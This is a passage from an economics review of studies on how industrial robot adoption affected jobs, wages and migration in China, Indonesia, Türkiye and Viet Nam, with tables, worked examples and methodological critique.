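Among people who still had jobs, hourly earnings fell by about 8 per cent and monthly hours rose by 8 per cent, leaving annual earnings roughly unchanged. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that people worked longer to make up for lower pay. The earnings results are less reliable than the employment results because they use self-reported pay and hours and cover only 2010 to 2014. The 2016 survey did not ask people who had stayed in the same job about their income.

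Older and less educated workers lost the most:

| Group | Change in employment for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Middle school or less | −9% |
| High school | −3.5% |
| Three-year college or more | no significant change |
| Aged 16–24 | −5% |
| Aged 25–44 | −5% |
| Aged 45–59 | −9% |

Men lost more than women in both employment and hourly pay. People aged 16 to 24 responded partly by retraining, and their participation in technical or work-related training rose by 4.2 percentage points from an average of 3.4 per cent. Workers over 45 did not train more, but more of them retired early. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the research, Giuntella and colleagues also reported that households in exposed cities borrowed 10 per cent more and kept their spending steady. The loss of work may therefore have left some families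 with debts, which employment figures do not measure.

The employment result was similar in many checks, including when Giuntella and colleagues removed robots in electronics or in vehicle making from the exposure measure, and when they controlled for trade and foreign investment. They also found no sign that exposure caused people to move to other cities.

The effect is still surprisingly large. In 2016 China had about 0.44 robots per thousand people in its labour force. Even if one standard deviation of exposure was as much as two robots per thousand workers, more than four times that average, the estimate would mean that each robot put about 27 people out of work, assuming the people in the survey were typical of their cities. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable figure for the United States was six. Chinese robots may have replaced more people because Chinese factories used more labour.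 But cities with more factories of every kind also count as more exposed, so the estimate may include job losses from a wider decline in factory work.

### When exports slowed

China's factories did face such a shock in these years. Manufacturing exports grew by 30 per cent in 2010 and shrank by 7 per cent in 2016. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, asked whether cities that already had robots coped better. ("Slowbalization" means a slowdown in the growth of world trade.)

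The researchers studied 296 prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and the counties around it. In each prefecture, they counted the robots that local firms had imported by 2010 and measured how exports changed in each year to 2016. To isolate falls in foreign demand, they predicted each prefecture's exports from its initial products and from trade in those products among other countries.

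Slowing exports reduced employment, but by less where firms had imported more robots. Ma and colleagues compared a prefecture at the 75th percentile of robots per person with one at the 25th percentile, which had none. For an export shock of $61 per working-age person, the yearly change in the share of people in work was about 0.16 percentage points higher in the prefecture with robots. They found no clear effect on wages over the same period.

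Tax records suggest how this happened. Firms in places with more robots increased their domestic sales more, and hired more workers on net, than firms elsewhere facing the same export shock. Their foreign sales were no different. Robots may have helped these firms replace foreign customers with Chinese ones by lowering costs or making it easier to switch products. If they took those customers from Chinese firms in other prefectures, some of the job losses moved there. The firms also hired more managers with college degrees, which fits the evidence that robots benefit educated workers more than others.

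It is less certain that the robots themselves made the difference. Places that imported robots before 2010 may also have had better managers, richer local customers or more modern products, any of which would help a firm find new buyers. Ma and colleagues used robot installations abroad as an instrument, but they allocated these to prefectures according to where Chinese firms had already imported robots, so the instrument may also pick up those places' other advantages. The result held when they controlled for earlier robot imports, exposure to other innovations and each prefecture's own trend, and they found no significant sign of the pattern between 2006 and 2010. These checks make it more plausible that robots made the difference, though a place's ability to adapt might become visible only when exports weaken.

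### How the results can fit together

Firms that adopt robots can grow while workers in the same city lose their jobs. In a hypothetical city, two factories employ 1,000 people each. One installs robots. Over the next few years, 250 of its original workers leave and it hires 350 new people, so it grows to 1,100. The other factory loses orders and cuts 60 jobs, leaving 940.

A study of adopters would show 100 more jobs, and a count of all factory jobs in the city would show 40 more. But 310 of the original 2,000 workers have lost or left their jobs. If 100 of them find no other work, a survey that follows the original workers would show a 5 per cent fall in employment. All three results are correct, because people outside the original group took many of the new jobs.

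The Chinese studies differ in this way. Freeman and colleagues counted all of a firm's employees, while Giuntella and colleagues followed people who already had wage jobs in 2010 and so left out those who started later. Some of these newcomers were probably graduates, since Lin and Li found gains for graduates. Others may have been rural migrants. Qi, Zhang and Xu found that employment of rural migrants rose with robot use between 2013 and 2018, although migrants often do the simple, repetitive work that robots might be expected to take over.

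The studies also cover different periods. Freeman and colleagues studied 2001 to 2012, when exports were mostly booming and a firm that cut its costs could often find more customers. Much of the period from 2010 to 2016 was harder, so the same saving in labour may have produced less growth. A 2025 study in the Chinese journal *Management World*, summarised by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics, covers 2015 to 2023 and again finds a gain in firm employment, but a tiny one. When robot prices fell by 1 per cent, employment rose by about 0.008 per cent. At that rate, halving the price of robots would raise employment by roughly half a per cent.

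The results of Ma and colleagues do not rule out losses for individual workers, because robots can help a city keep its factories open while changing whom those factories employ. Their main estimate also concerns how much harm an export shock does, not whether robots raise employment in normal times.

Some of the conflict remains, because Ma and colleagues also found that overall employment grew more in places with more robots, whereas Giuntella and colleagues found large losses in exposed cities during the same years. Newcomers could account for the difference only if they took a great many jobs. The robots imported by 2010 may also have helped firms expand while the much larger wave after 2012 displaced more people, or one of the comparisons may reflect something other than robots. Researchers could test these explanations by linking workers' employment histories to the firms that bought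 robots, as Bessen and colleagues did in the Netherlands. They could then see how many people who left an automating factory found other work, and who took the jobs it added.

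## Indonesian factories in the first wave of robot imports

Indonesia began buying robots in quantity later than China and on a much smaller scale. Its factories imported about 350 a year until 2009 and almost 3,000 in 2015. *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country* (Calì and Presidente, 2021) uses data on factories and local labour markets from 2008 to 2015. It found almost no effect on the number of jobs in the plants most exposed to robots, but factory employment grew faster in the places with the most exposure.

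In 2011 Indonesia had 0.018 robots per thousand workers, compared with 0.04 in Mexico and 0.1 in China. Within Indonesia, robots were most common in motor vehicles and in rubber and plastics, an industry that includes makers of tyres and other car parts. By 2015 Indonesian vehicle makers used robots about as intensively as those in rich countries, while textile and paper makers had installed none.

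The plant data come from a government survey that covers nearly all manufacturing plants with at least 20 employees. Calì and Presidente kept only complete records, which left 55,417 yearly observations on 22,288 plants. That averages about two and a half observations per plant over eight years, so many plants appear too briefly to show how they changed as their industry automated.

### Estimating exposure from workers' schooling

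The survey does not record which plants own robots. Calì and Presidente therefore estimated each plant's exposure from its industry and its workers' education:

exposure of plant f in year t = [robots shipped to f's industry in year t, per thousand workers in that industry in 2006] × [share of f's workers with secondary education in 2006]

Secondary education here means junior or senior high school. Both the number of workers in the industry and the education share stay at their 2006 values.

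Take two hypothetical tyre factories, in an industry where shipments rise from one robot per thousand workers to three:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with secondary education in 2006 | 80% | 30% |
| Exposure at one robot per thousand workers | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Exposure at three robots per thousand workers | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Increase in exposure | 1.6 | 0.6 |

If employment then falls by 1 per cent at Plant A and does not change at Plant B, the estimated effect is a loss of 1 per cent for each unit of exposure. The method compares plants in the same industry and year, so the estimate leaves out anything that affects both plants equally, such as a boom in tyre sales or a shared effect of robots.

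Calì and Presidente chose education because they expected robots to take over routine manual work. They identified the production jobs that robots could do by matching job titles to robot applications such as handling materials. In a 2007 labour force survey, 59 per cent of the Indonesians in those jobs had secondary education, 39 per cent had primary education at most, and 2 per cent had more than secondary.

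But these proportions are almost the same as in factories generally. In the average plant in the study, 61 per cent of workers had secondary education. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of workers, but it gives little sign that people with secondary education were especially likely to do work that robots could take over.

The investment data provide better support. When an industry received one more robot per thousand workers, plants whose share of secondary-educated workers was one standard deviation above average invested 9 per cent more in machinery. Calì and Presidente took lower investment at plants with many primary-educated workers as further confirmation, but this is nearly the same test. Hardly any factory workers had more than secondary education, so a plant with a high primary share almost always had a low secondary share. The investment figures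 include all machinery, so they do not establish that these plants bought robots.

A more serious problem would arise if plants with better-educated workers were already improving faster in the industries that bought robots. A foreign car maker might, for example, give more orders to its most modern suppliers. Calì and Presidente controlled for permanent differences between plants and for an index of each plant's innovation and computer use in 2006. These controls would account for some of the advantages of modern plants, but not for new orders unrelated to robots.

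### Cheaper production, almost the same number of jobs

The table gives the 2021 estimates. The last column shows how one more robot per thousand workers in the industry affects a plant with the average share of secondary-educated workers, relative to a plant in the same industry with no secondary-educated workers. One more robot per thousand workers is a large increase, since the sample average was only 0.18.

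| Outcome | Coefficient per unit of exposure | Effect on the average plant |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.006 | −0.4% |
| Production workers | −0.023 | −1.4% |
| Other workers | +0.050 | +3.1% |
| Productivity | +0.029 | +1.8% |
| Cost of making one more unit | −0.086 | −5% |
| Markup | +0.051 | +3% |
| Revenue | +0.041 | +2.5% |
| Exports as a share of revenue | +0.004 | +0.2 percentage points |
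| Imported share of inputs | +0.004 | +0.2 percentage points |

Productivity here is the physical output a plant gets from given inputs, and the markup is price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If costs fell by 5 per cent and markups rose by 3 per cent, prices fell by only about 2 per cent. Plants therefore seem to have kept more than half of the saving, which would have limited the growth in sales and jobs. Calì and Presidente take the higher markups as a sign of better products, since robots can assemble parts more precisely. They also see the rise in trade as evidence that exposed plants became more involved in global value chains, in which firms in several countries each make part of one good.

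The estimated employment loss is not robust enough to show that robots cut jobs. It was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when Calì and Presidente allowed for correlation between repeated observations of the same plant. When they used a broader measure of exposure, which combined education with plant size, foreign ownership and trade, the effect on employment was almost exactly zero. The results for costs and markups held in both checks, although they were weaker with the broader measure. On this evidence, exposed plants became more efficient and employed about as many people as they would have otherwise.

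### Jobs at suppliers

One more robot per thousand workers raised the average plant's spending on domestic inputs by 4 per cent. Calì and Presidente wanted to know whether suppliers hired more people as a result, so they used the survey's detailed records of what plants buy to estimate how many robots each industry's customers had.

Employment at suppliers rose with their customers' use of robots, but the increase was not statistically significant in the basic comparison. It became significant when the researchers used robot imports in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, as an instrument for Indonesia's robot imports. In that estimate, one more robot per thousand workers among customers raised employment by about 3.6 per cent at suppliers that had no robot exposure of their own.

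Including customers' robots also reversed the result for exposed plants. Among plants with enough data for this test, the estimated effect on the average plant changed from a loss of 0.9 per cent to a gain of 1.7 per cent, or 1.1 per cent with the instrument. Calì and Presidente argue that the original comparison made exposed plants look worse because other plants in the same industry had gained jobs by supplying them.

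Another possible explanation is that the estimated gain may describe industries with few robots. The new equation also allowed the effect of a plant's own exposure to vary with the number of robots its customers had. Most factory inputs go to plants in the same broad industry, so customers have many robots mainly when the plant's own industry does too. In the version without the instrument, the effect of a plant's own exposure turns negative once customers have more than about 1.6 robots per thousand workers, but that pattern could appear even if suppliers gained nothing.

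The published formula also makes the supplier result harder to rely on. It weights robots in each industry by the share of inputs that a plant's industry buys from that industry, which would measure automation among suppliers instead of customers. This may only be a notation error.

Calì and Presidente (2022), in *Robots For Economic Development*, concluded more firmly that automation raised employment, and a journal version followed in 2025. In a column on the revised study, they reported that one more robot per thousand workers raised a plant's employment by 1 per cent and its productivity by 7 per cent, and cut the cost of making one more unit by 10 per cent. All these estimates control for customers' robots. Both versions cover the same years, so the change from a small loss to a small gain seems to come at least partly from how the researchers set up the comparison.

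Estimates for individual plants also leave out jobs that disappear when factories close. In the 2021 version, ten more robots per thousand workers in an industry led to 17 more plants opening and 41 more closing, though both estimates are imprecise. If the plants that closed had lost customers to automated rivals, employment at the surviving plants would not reflect some of the jobs lost to business stealing.

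### Factory towns and the car industry

Calì and Presidente studied jobs across whole areas by comparing Indonesia's regencies, administrative districts with an average of about 800,000 people. Only 5 per cent of the workforce worked outside their home regency in 2010, so each regency is close to being a separate labour market. The researchers estimated exposure to robots from local industries and occupations, again using OECD robot imports as an instrument, and compared changes in employment between 2008 and 2015.

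In regencies with one standard deviation more exposure, employment grew about 6 per cent more in manufacturing and about 3 per cent more in services, while employment in farming and mining fell by almost 10 per cent relative to other regencies. The gain in total employment was about 2 per cent and not statistically significant, so people may have moved from farms and mines into factories and services. The figures cover wage employees but not the self-employed, so they do not measure the overall change in informal work.

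Regencies with similar industries tend to have good and bad years at the same time, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. When Calì and Presidente calculated margins of error that allow for this, the gain in manufacturing employment was no longer statistically significant, although the gain in services was significant.

Their 2021 exposure measure also ignored the size of each local industry. It used the proportion of the industry's workers who were in replaceable jobs, so a regency with one small car parts workshop could count as highly exposed. The revised study used the standard shift-share design, which accounts for industry size. Using this design, Calì and Presidente reported that employment grew 31 percentage points more in regencies with one additional robot per thousand workers. Few regencies came near such an increase in robots. A rise equal to Indonesia's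 average robot density in 2011 would imply an employment gain of only about 0.6 percentage points.

Like other instruments based on robot use abroad, OECD robot imports do not separate the effect of robots from other changes in the industries that use them. Vehicle makers use many robots in almost every country, so the most exposed regencies will tend to be those that make cars and tyres. Calì and Presidente controlled for world exports in each industry, which should account for foreign demand. But if Indonesians were buying more cars, those regencies would have gained jobs even without robots.

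A more recent analysis of local labour markets in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam also found that robot adoption raised employment and labour earnings, according to a summary on the website eTrade for all.

### Owners and educated workers gained more

In the 2021 study, one more robot per thousand workers reduced labour's share of value added by about 3 percentage points in the average plant, from an average of 61.5 per cent. Value added is the value of a plant's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. Labour's share fell because the wage bill did not keep up with growing output, but Calì and Presidente found no significant change in average wages at exposed plants.

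They conclude that most of the gains went to the plants' owners, but the direct evidence for this is weaker because the rise in profits was not statistically significant. The labour share figures are also erratic. In one record the wage bill was 481 times value added, and a few such records can distort an average.

Using the labour force surveys of 2008 and 2015, Calì and Presidente found that an extra year of schooling raised wages more in regencies with higher exposure, especially within manufacturing. This fits the plant results, in which production jobs fell while jobs for accountants, sales staff and analysts grew. Production workers averaged ten years of education and other employees twelve.

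### Why the first robots might help most

The Indonesian results are more favourable than those for Chinese cities exposed to robots, where Giuntella and colleagues found large job losses. Calì and Presidente suggest that robots have diminishing returns. Factories first automate the routine tasks in which people have the least advantage over machines, so the first robots save a lot of money. Later robots take over tasks that people do relatively well, so they save less but still displace workers.

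Restrepo's formula for the change in employment is (ε − λ) × g − d, where g is the productivity gain and d is the share of workers' tasks that robots take over. The productivity gain shrinks as automation advances. Suppose ε − λ is 2 and a robot takes over 2 per cent of workers' tasks. If productivity rises by 1.5 per cent, employment grows by 1 per cent. If it rises by only 0.5 per cent, employment falls by 1 per cent.

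Indonesia's low robot density is consistent with this explanation, but many other differences between Indonesia and China could also explain the results. Comparing Indonesian plants gives better evidence. Calì and Presidente ranked plants by their initial exposure and found that the effect on employment was smaller in roughly the top fifth, and still positive but no longer statistically significant in the top tenth. The productivity gains followed a similar pattern. They also tested the explanation across countries.

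The comparison between plants is limited because initial exposure depends on a plant's industry and its workers' education. The most exposed plants probably include many car and tyre makers, which may respond differently to robots for reasons unrelated to how many they already have.

Low wages are also a problem for the theory, because even the first robots may save little money where labour is cheap. In the 2021 study, Calì and Presidente suggest another explanation that does not depend on saving wages: robots may do work to a standard that local workers are not trained to reach. As evidence, they cite Indonesian students' low scores in international tests and the higher markups and exports of exposed plants. They do not explain why so few Indonesian factories bought robots if the benefits are so large.

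### Firms that imported automated machines

Ing and Zhang (2023), in *Automation in Indonesia*, matched a survey of about 35,000 manufacturers a year to customs records, so they did not have to estimate exposure. They counted a firm as an adopter if it imported automation equipment between 2008 and 2012. The equipment included robots, computer-controlled machine tools, and weaving and knitting machines.

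The broader definition changes which industries appear to be automating. Textile firms accounted for 61 per cent of the value of these imports in 2008 and a quarter in 2012, although the robot counts show no adoption in textiles. Robots made up only 11 per cent of the equipment imported in 2012.

Adopters employed about 2.7 times as many people as other firms in the same industry and region, after allowing for differences in trade and foreign ownership. From 2008 to 2012, their employment grew 12 per cent more than at other firms with similar starting points, or 23 per cent more in a smaller sample with more controls. Almost all of the growth was in production jobs, whereas production jobs declined in the exposed plants that Calì and Presidente studied.

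Ing and Zhang describe these results as associations and do not claim that the machines created the jobs. Their caution seems warranted, because adopters' output in the larger sample grew about 16 per cent more than other firms', only slightly faster than their employment. If the machines had mainly replaced people, output per worker should have risen much more. The pattern looks more like firms winning orders and adding both workers and equipment to meet them, though machines that improved quality could also have helped win those orders. The customs records also exclude equipment that firms bought from Indonesian dealers or before 2008.

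*Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Ing and Grossman (2025), summarises the research as showing that automatic machines increased labour productivity by 49 per cent. That figure matches the gap in value added per worker between firms that adopted the machines and other firms, but much of the gap may have existed before the adopters bought them.

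## Districts, firms and workers in Türkiye

In Türkiye, social security records link each registered worker to an employer, so researchers can count jobs and also follow the people who hold them. The Indonesian studies counted jobs in plants and regencies but did not follow workers. *Robots, Employment and Wages* (Aytun, Kılıcaslan and colleagues, 2023) combined the Turkish records for 2014 to 2021 with IFR robot counts. Districts with more exposure to robots gained jobs, but people who already worked in the more exposed industries lost days of work. The journal version (2026) keeps both findings.

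### More jobs in districts that make cars

Aytun and colleagues compared 861 districts using a shift-share design, based on each district's industries in 2014 and robot growth from 2014 to 2021. Their instrument was robot growth in the same industries in eight European countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain. The table gives the estimates that use this instrument.

| Outcome, 2014–2021 | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers |
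|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.3% |
| Manufacturing employment | +7.5% |
| Employment outside manufacturing | +1.6% (weak evidence) |
| Share of the population in work | +0.7 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Average wage | +0.6% (not significant) |

The margin of error for the gain in total employment runs from about 0.9 to 5.7 per cent. Most of the new jobs in Türkiye were in factories, whereas exposed regions in Germany lost factory jobs and gained service jobs. People aged 18 to 34 gained the most. Within manufacturing, routine and non-routine jobs grew by similar amounts, so there was no clear skill upgrading. However, many workers' records lacked a usable occupation code.

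The car industry, which had about half of Türkiye's robots, accounts for the overall gain. When Aytun and colleagues separated its robots from the rest, they found that one more car-industry robot per thousand workers raised total employment by 3.6 per cent. For robots in other industries, they estimated a fall of 0.8 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly −10 to +8 per cent. The increase in these other robots hardly varied between districts. The most exposed district gained 18.2 robots per thousand workers in total, but no district gained more than 3.6 when car-industry robots were excluded. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effects of robots outside car making.

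The main estimate is also very large. A 3.3 per cent gain on 1,000 jobs is 33 more jobs per robot, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a loss of about six jobs per robot in exposed areas of the United States. Cılasun (2023), in *Discussion of Robots, Employment and Wages*, also objected that the coefficients were very large and lacked an interpretation. A new car plant might well bring 33 jobs for every robot, but most of those jobs would come from the decision to build the plant there.

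The European instrument does not solve this problem, because strong European demand for cars could raise both robot use in Europe and hiring at Turkish plants. The collapse of the lira in 2018 also made Turkish exports cheaper abroad, which may have helped districts with car plants. Cılasun criticised the use of a single difference between 2014 and 2021, because much else happened in between and the records cover every year.

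Aytun and colleagues tested whether districts more exposed to robots were already growing faster between 2010 and 2014, and found no significant difference. However, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 4 per cent more factory jobs over those four years and 7.5 per cent more over the next seven, or about 1 per cent a year in both periods. The earlier estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be zero, but exposed districts may have just kept gaining factory jobs at the same pace. Total employment had not grown faster in these districts before 2014, so an earlier trend is a weaker explanation for the gain in total employment.

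The 2026 version links the result to Türkiye's distance from the global productivity frontier, on the reasoning that robots help more where production is initially less efficient. Calì and Presidente similarly argued that the first robots in Indonesia saved the most money. Türkiye did have fewer robots per worker than the other countries in the comparison. But its gains came from the industry with the most robots, and if robots are most useful where they are scarce, the gains should be clearest in industries that have few of them.

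### People who already had factory jobs

Aytun and colleagues also followed 2.77 million people who worked in manufacturing in 2014. They added up each person's days worked and earnings through 2021, then compared people in industries that gained many robots with people in industries that gained few. The table gives the estimates for one more robot per thousand workers in a person's original industry.

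| Where people worked | Days of work | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Original firm | −1.634 | +1.196 |
| Other manufacturing firms | +0.148 | +1.536 |
| Outside manufacturing | −0.155 | +1.055 |
| All employers | −1.641 | +3.787 |

Almost all the lost work was at the original firm. Workers in exposed industries spent slightly more time at other manufacturers, mainly in the same narrow industry, and slightly less time outside manufacturing. In 2023, Aytun and colleagues took job growth in services as proof that displaced factory workers had moved there. Cılasun asked how they could know that from district totals, and the worker estimates suggest that displaced workers did not move to services. The 2026 version attributes the district gains to expanding firms and newly hired workers.

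The size of the loss is hard to judge. The working paper describes the outcomes as logarithms, but its figures for the parts add up to the figure for the total, which logarithms would not do. If the figures are days, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the average person's work by less than two days over the whole period. In conference slides from October 2023, Aytun, Kılıcaslan and colleagues (2023) also reported a larger loss across all employers, 3.128, which is almost twice the figure in the December working paper.

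The published margins of error are tiny, but they were calculated as if 2.77 million people were independent observations. Exposure differs only between industries, and the IFR data divide the whole economy into 17 industries, so a slump in one or two of them could greatly affect the result.

Lost days do not always mean dismissal. Some workers retire or leave for a better job, and others take informal work, which the social security records do not cover.

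Total earnings rose even though days of work fell, so at least some of these workers must have earned more per day. At the original firm, nearly all of the gain was among people whose recorded occupation changed (+1.182), while the change for people who kept the same job was an insignificant +0.015. The largest gain, +2.290, was among people who changed both firm and occupation. Aytun and colleagues conclude that robots complement the workers who stay, especially those who change occupation.

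Cılasun's criticism of the data weakens that conclusion. Employers reported occupations poorly before 2018, so many of the recorded changes in occupation may be corrections. A higher average also does not mean that people who lost their jobs benefited, since raises for those who stayed could outweigh the losses of those who left. Average wages in exposed districts did not rise significantly, perhaps because the new workers were younger and started on lower pay.

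### How a district gains jobs while its workers lose them

A hypothetical district has one car-parts plant, which employs 200 people in 2014. The table compares what happens by 2021 with and without robots.

| | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Original workers still at the plant | 160 | 130 |
| Workers hired since 2014 | 40 | 90 |
| Total workers in 2021 | 200 | 220 |

A count of jobs in the district shows a gain of 20, or 10 per cent, but 30 of the original 200 workers are no longer at the plant. Suppose these 30 leave at the end of 2017 and find no other registered work by the end of 2021. At 300 working days a year, each loses 1,200 days. The average loss across the original 200 workers is 180 days, although 170 of them lost none.

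### The minimum-wage rise of 2016

Customs records can identify which Turkish firms have robots, which the exposure estimates do not. In 2016 the government raised the minimum wage by 33.5 per cent. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, Akgündüz, Aytun and Cılasun (2024) used import data up to 2019 to test whether firms responded by buying robots. Slides by Akgündüz and colleagues from the same year give the figures by firm size.

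| Size of firm | Manufacturing firms | Robot importers, 2010–2019 | Share that imported robots | Share of workers on the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 workers | 211,073 | 62 | 0.03% | 88% |
| Small (10–49) | 46,725 | 146 | 0.3% | 60% |
| Medium (50–249) | 10,120 | 221 | 2.2% | 34% |
| Large (250 or more) | 2,006 | 258 | 12.9% | 11% |

The wage rise affected the largest share of workers in the firms least likely to import robots. Customs records probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because small firms are more likely to buy robots from a local dealer.

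Akgündüz and colleagues measured the share of each firm's workers who earned close to the minimum wage in 2015. They tested whether firms with a higher share became more likely to import robots after the minimum wage rose, compared with other firms in the same industry and province. They found no significant effect across all firms. The effect was about 0.4 percentage points larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, and 2.7 percentage points larger in large firms than in small ones. In a conference version earlier in 2024, the figure for large firms was 2.4.

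These figures compare a firm where nobody earned the minimum wage with one where everybody did. The paper's abstract attributes them to a "one-point increase" in the share of minimum-wage workers, which is easy to misread as one percentage point, making the effect seem a hundred times too large. When that share rose by 10 percentage points in a large firm, the firm's probability of importing robots rose by only about 0.27 percentage points.

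By a rough calculation from the estimates and the average shares in the table, the wage rise would have led about 6 large firms and 15 medium-sized ones to start importing robots, compared with 716 manufacturers that imported them at some point in the decade. Chinese firms also bought more robots when minimum wages rose, but the number of extra adopters was also small.

### Why large firms buy first

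A robot has a large fixed cost. The firm has to buy it, fit it into the production line, program it and train people to run it, whether it then works eight hours a day or twenty-four.

Suppose a robot costs $90,000 to buy and install, and replaces one worker per shift, each costing $10,000 a year. A large plant that runs three shifts saves $30,000 a year and recovers its money in three years. A workshop that runs one shift needs nine years. If wages rise by 33.5 per cent, the large plant recovers its money in 2.2 years and the workshop in 6.7. If both owners require the robot to pay for itself within two and a half years, only the large plant's owner buys it, and only after the wage rise.

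Large firms can also use the same engineers and much of the same programming for many robots, and they can survive one bad investment more easily. A case study of Turkish car-parts makers, *KOBİ'lerde İşbirlikçi Robotların Entegrasyonu* (2026) ("Integrating Collaborative Robots in Small and Medium-Sized Firms"), identifies high investment costs and uncertain returns as the reasons few smaller firms use collaborative robots, which are designed to work beside people.

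Firms can also respond to higher wages without automating. Akgündüz, Aytun and Cılasun (2025), in *Firm-Level Effects of Minimum Wages*, found that the 2016 minimum-wage rise increased manufacturers' prices by about 1.8 per cent. Firms facing more competition have less room to raise prices, which may be why the robot response was stronger in industries where sales were spread over many firms. Some small employers may have avoided the higher wage by employing workers informally. *Heterogeneous Effects of Minimum Wage on Labor Market Outcomes* reports that a minimum-wage rise in Türkiye may have increased informal employment among people without higher education, especially in small firms.

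Akgündüz and colleagues studied robot purchases but did not estimate what happened to jobs afterwards. Customs records like theirs could still improve the district study, which assigns as many robots to 50 car-parts workshops of 20 workers each as to one plant of 1,000.

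## Robots in Viet Nam's export industries

Between 2010 and 2022 the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers in Viet Nam grew more than thirtyfold, one of the fastest rises in the world. Arias and colleagues compared Vietnamese districts from 2014 to 2020 and found that employment and wages grew more where exposure to robots was higher. They attribute the extra jobs to growing exports. Job growth in registered firms was so much smaller that their main estimate probably includes the effects of something besides robots.

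### Where the robots went

Until the mid-2010s, most of Viet Nam's few robots were in the rubber and plastics industry. From 2016, makers of electronics and electrical equipment installed them in large numbers, and car makers installed some. These four industries employed just under 3 per cent of Vietnamese workers in 2020 but supplied 32.5 per cent of the country's exports in 2015 and 41.5 per cent in 2022. The textile industry employed about three times as many people and had hardly any robots.

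The surge is surprising in a country with cheap labour. *Future Jobs*, a World Bank report on East Asia and the Pacific (Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues, 2025), compares the price of a robot with the cost of the workers it replaces. It estimates that in lower-income countries robots pay for themselves only in industries such as rubber and plastics, which use simple robots. That fits Viet Nam's first robots but not the later ones in electronics. In the 2026 study, Arias and colleagues link robot adoption in Viet Nam to foreign-owned companies and exporters, which take part in global value chains that require high quality.

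No available data show which Vietnamese firms have robots, so the study used a shift-share design based on each district's industries in 2011, with robot adoption in 56 other countries as the instrument. Robot growth in Viet Nam's industries was closely correlated with growth in the same industries abroad, with a coefficient of 0.91.

The job figures come from two government surveys. The Labour Force Survey asks people about their work, including informal work and self-employment. The Enterprise Survey covers all registered firms with at least 30 employees and a sample of smaller ones. Arias and colleagues left out 2021 and 2022 because lockdowns disrupted the economy and the surveys.

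### How large the gains were

The table gives the Labour Force Survey estimates for one more robot per thousand workers. The second column leaves out the most exposed 1 per cent of districts.

| Outcome, 2014–2020 | All 680 districts | Without the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +6.2% (weak evidence) | +9.5% |
| Formal wage jobs | +3.1% (not significant) | +7.0% (not significant) |
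| Informal wage jobs | +6.0% (not significant) | +9.5% (not significant) |
| Self-employment and family work | +5.5% (not significant) | +6.7% (weak evidence) |
| Working-age population | +5.7% (not significant) | +9.1% |
| Share of working-age people in work | +0.4 points (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Average hourly wage | +1.7% (not significant) | +3.3% |
| Average hourly wage in formal jobs | +2.5% | +4.7% |

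Arias and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 6 to 9 per cent in employment and 2 to 4 per cent in wages. Formal workers here are employees who contribute to the state pension system, and the wage figures exclude the self-employed.

An increase of one robot per thousand workers is large. Average exposure rose from 0.07 in 2014 to 0.78 in 2020, and most districts were far below the average. According to a map in *Future Jobs*, exposure in the median district rose by 0.005 robots per thousand workers a year, or 0.03 over six years. That six-year increase would have raised employment there by 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. A district at the 90th percentile gained about 1.1 robots per thousand workers, which implies 7 to 11 per cent more jobs.

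The estimate also implies a gain of 62 to 95 jobs per robot (6.2 to 9.5 per cent of 1,000 jobs), two or three times the already very large Turkish figure of 33. The real number would be higher still, because Arias and colleagues divided each industry's robots by its 1995 workforce, before most of the growth in Vietnamese manufacturing. As with Türkiye's car plants, most of those jobs may come from decisions to build new factories.

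Leaving out more of the highly exposed districts increases the estimated employment gain, which reaches 17 per cent without the top 25. Arias and colleagues suggest that robots displace more people where automation has gone furthest, much as Calì and Presidente argued for Indonesia. Alternatively, exposure may partly reflect where manufacturing was expanding anyway. The remaining districts differ little in exposure, so if their job growth had other causes, dividing it by a small difference in robots would make each robot appear to add many jobs.

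### Who moved in

Employment rose, but the proportion of people in work did not change because the population grew too. For example, if a district grows from 1,000 working-age people with 760 in work to 1,060 with 806 in work, employment rises by 6 per cent while the employment rate stays at 76 per cent.

Arias and colleagues attribute most of this population growth to migration. One more robot per thousand workers raised the number of recent arrivals by about 14 per cent, and the newcomers were mostly young or middle-aged and relatively well educated. More people with only primary education moved away.

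However, the measured migration seems too small to explain the population growth. In the average district, about 1.2 per cent of residents had arrived within the past year. A 14 per cent increase in that flow adds less than 0.2 per cent to the population each year, or about 1 per cent over six years, while the estimated population gain is 6 to 9 per cent. Exposed districts attract more migrants than average, which narrows the gap. The population totals may also be unreliable, since the survey was not designed to represent individual districts.

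Some of the migrants may have come for reasons unrelated to robots. Viet Nam's household registration system ties schooling and health care to a person's official address. In 2014, the first year of the study, the government made it harder to register in the largest cities, including Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. Arias and colleagues note that this gave people a reason to move to other provinces with growing industrial zones.

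### Who lost formal jobs

College-educated workers gained the most, with their employment in both formal and informal jobs rising by 5 to 15 per cent for each additional robot per thousand workers. Formal wage jobs for workers with only primary education fell by about 15 per cent. The losses were among labourers, machine operators and craft workers, who do much of the routine manual work in a factory.

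Unemployment among these workers did not rise significantly. A larger share of low-skilled employees in exposed districts worked informally, which suggests that people who lost factory jobs took work without pension contributions. But the study compares groups of workers and does not follow individuals. A district that attracts graduates while its less educated residents leave or retire would also lose low-skilled formal jobs, even if robots displaced no one.

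Men took most of the additional formal jobs, while women moved into informal wage work and self-employment. Employment rose less for people over 50. Wages rose most for the highest-paid quarters of the workforce and did not rise for the lowest-paid quarter.

Arias and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how many jobs robots created and displaced between 2018 and 2022:

| Group | Estimated change | Margin of error | Share of the group's jobs in 2022 |
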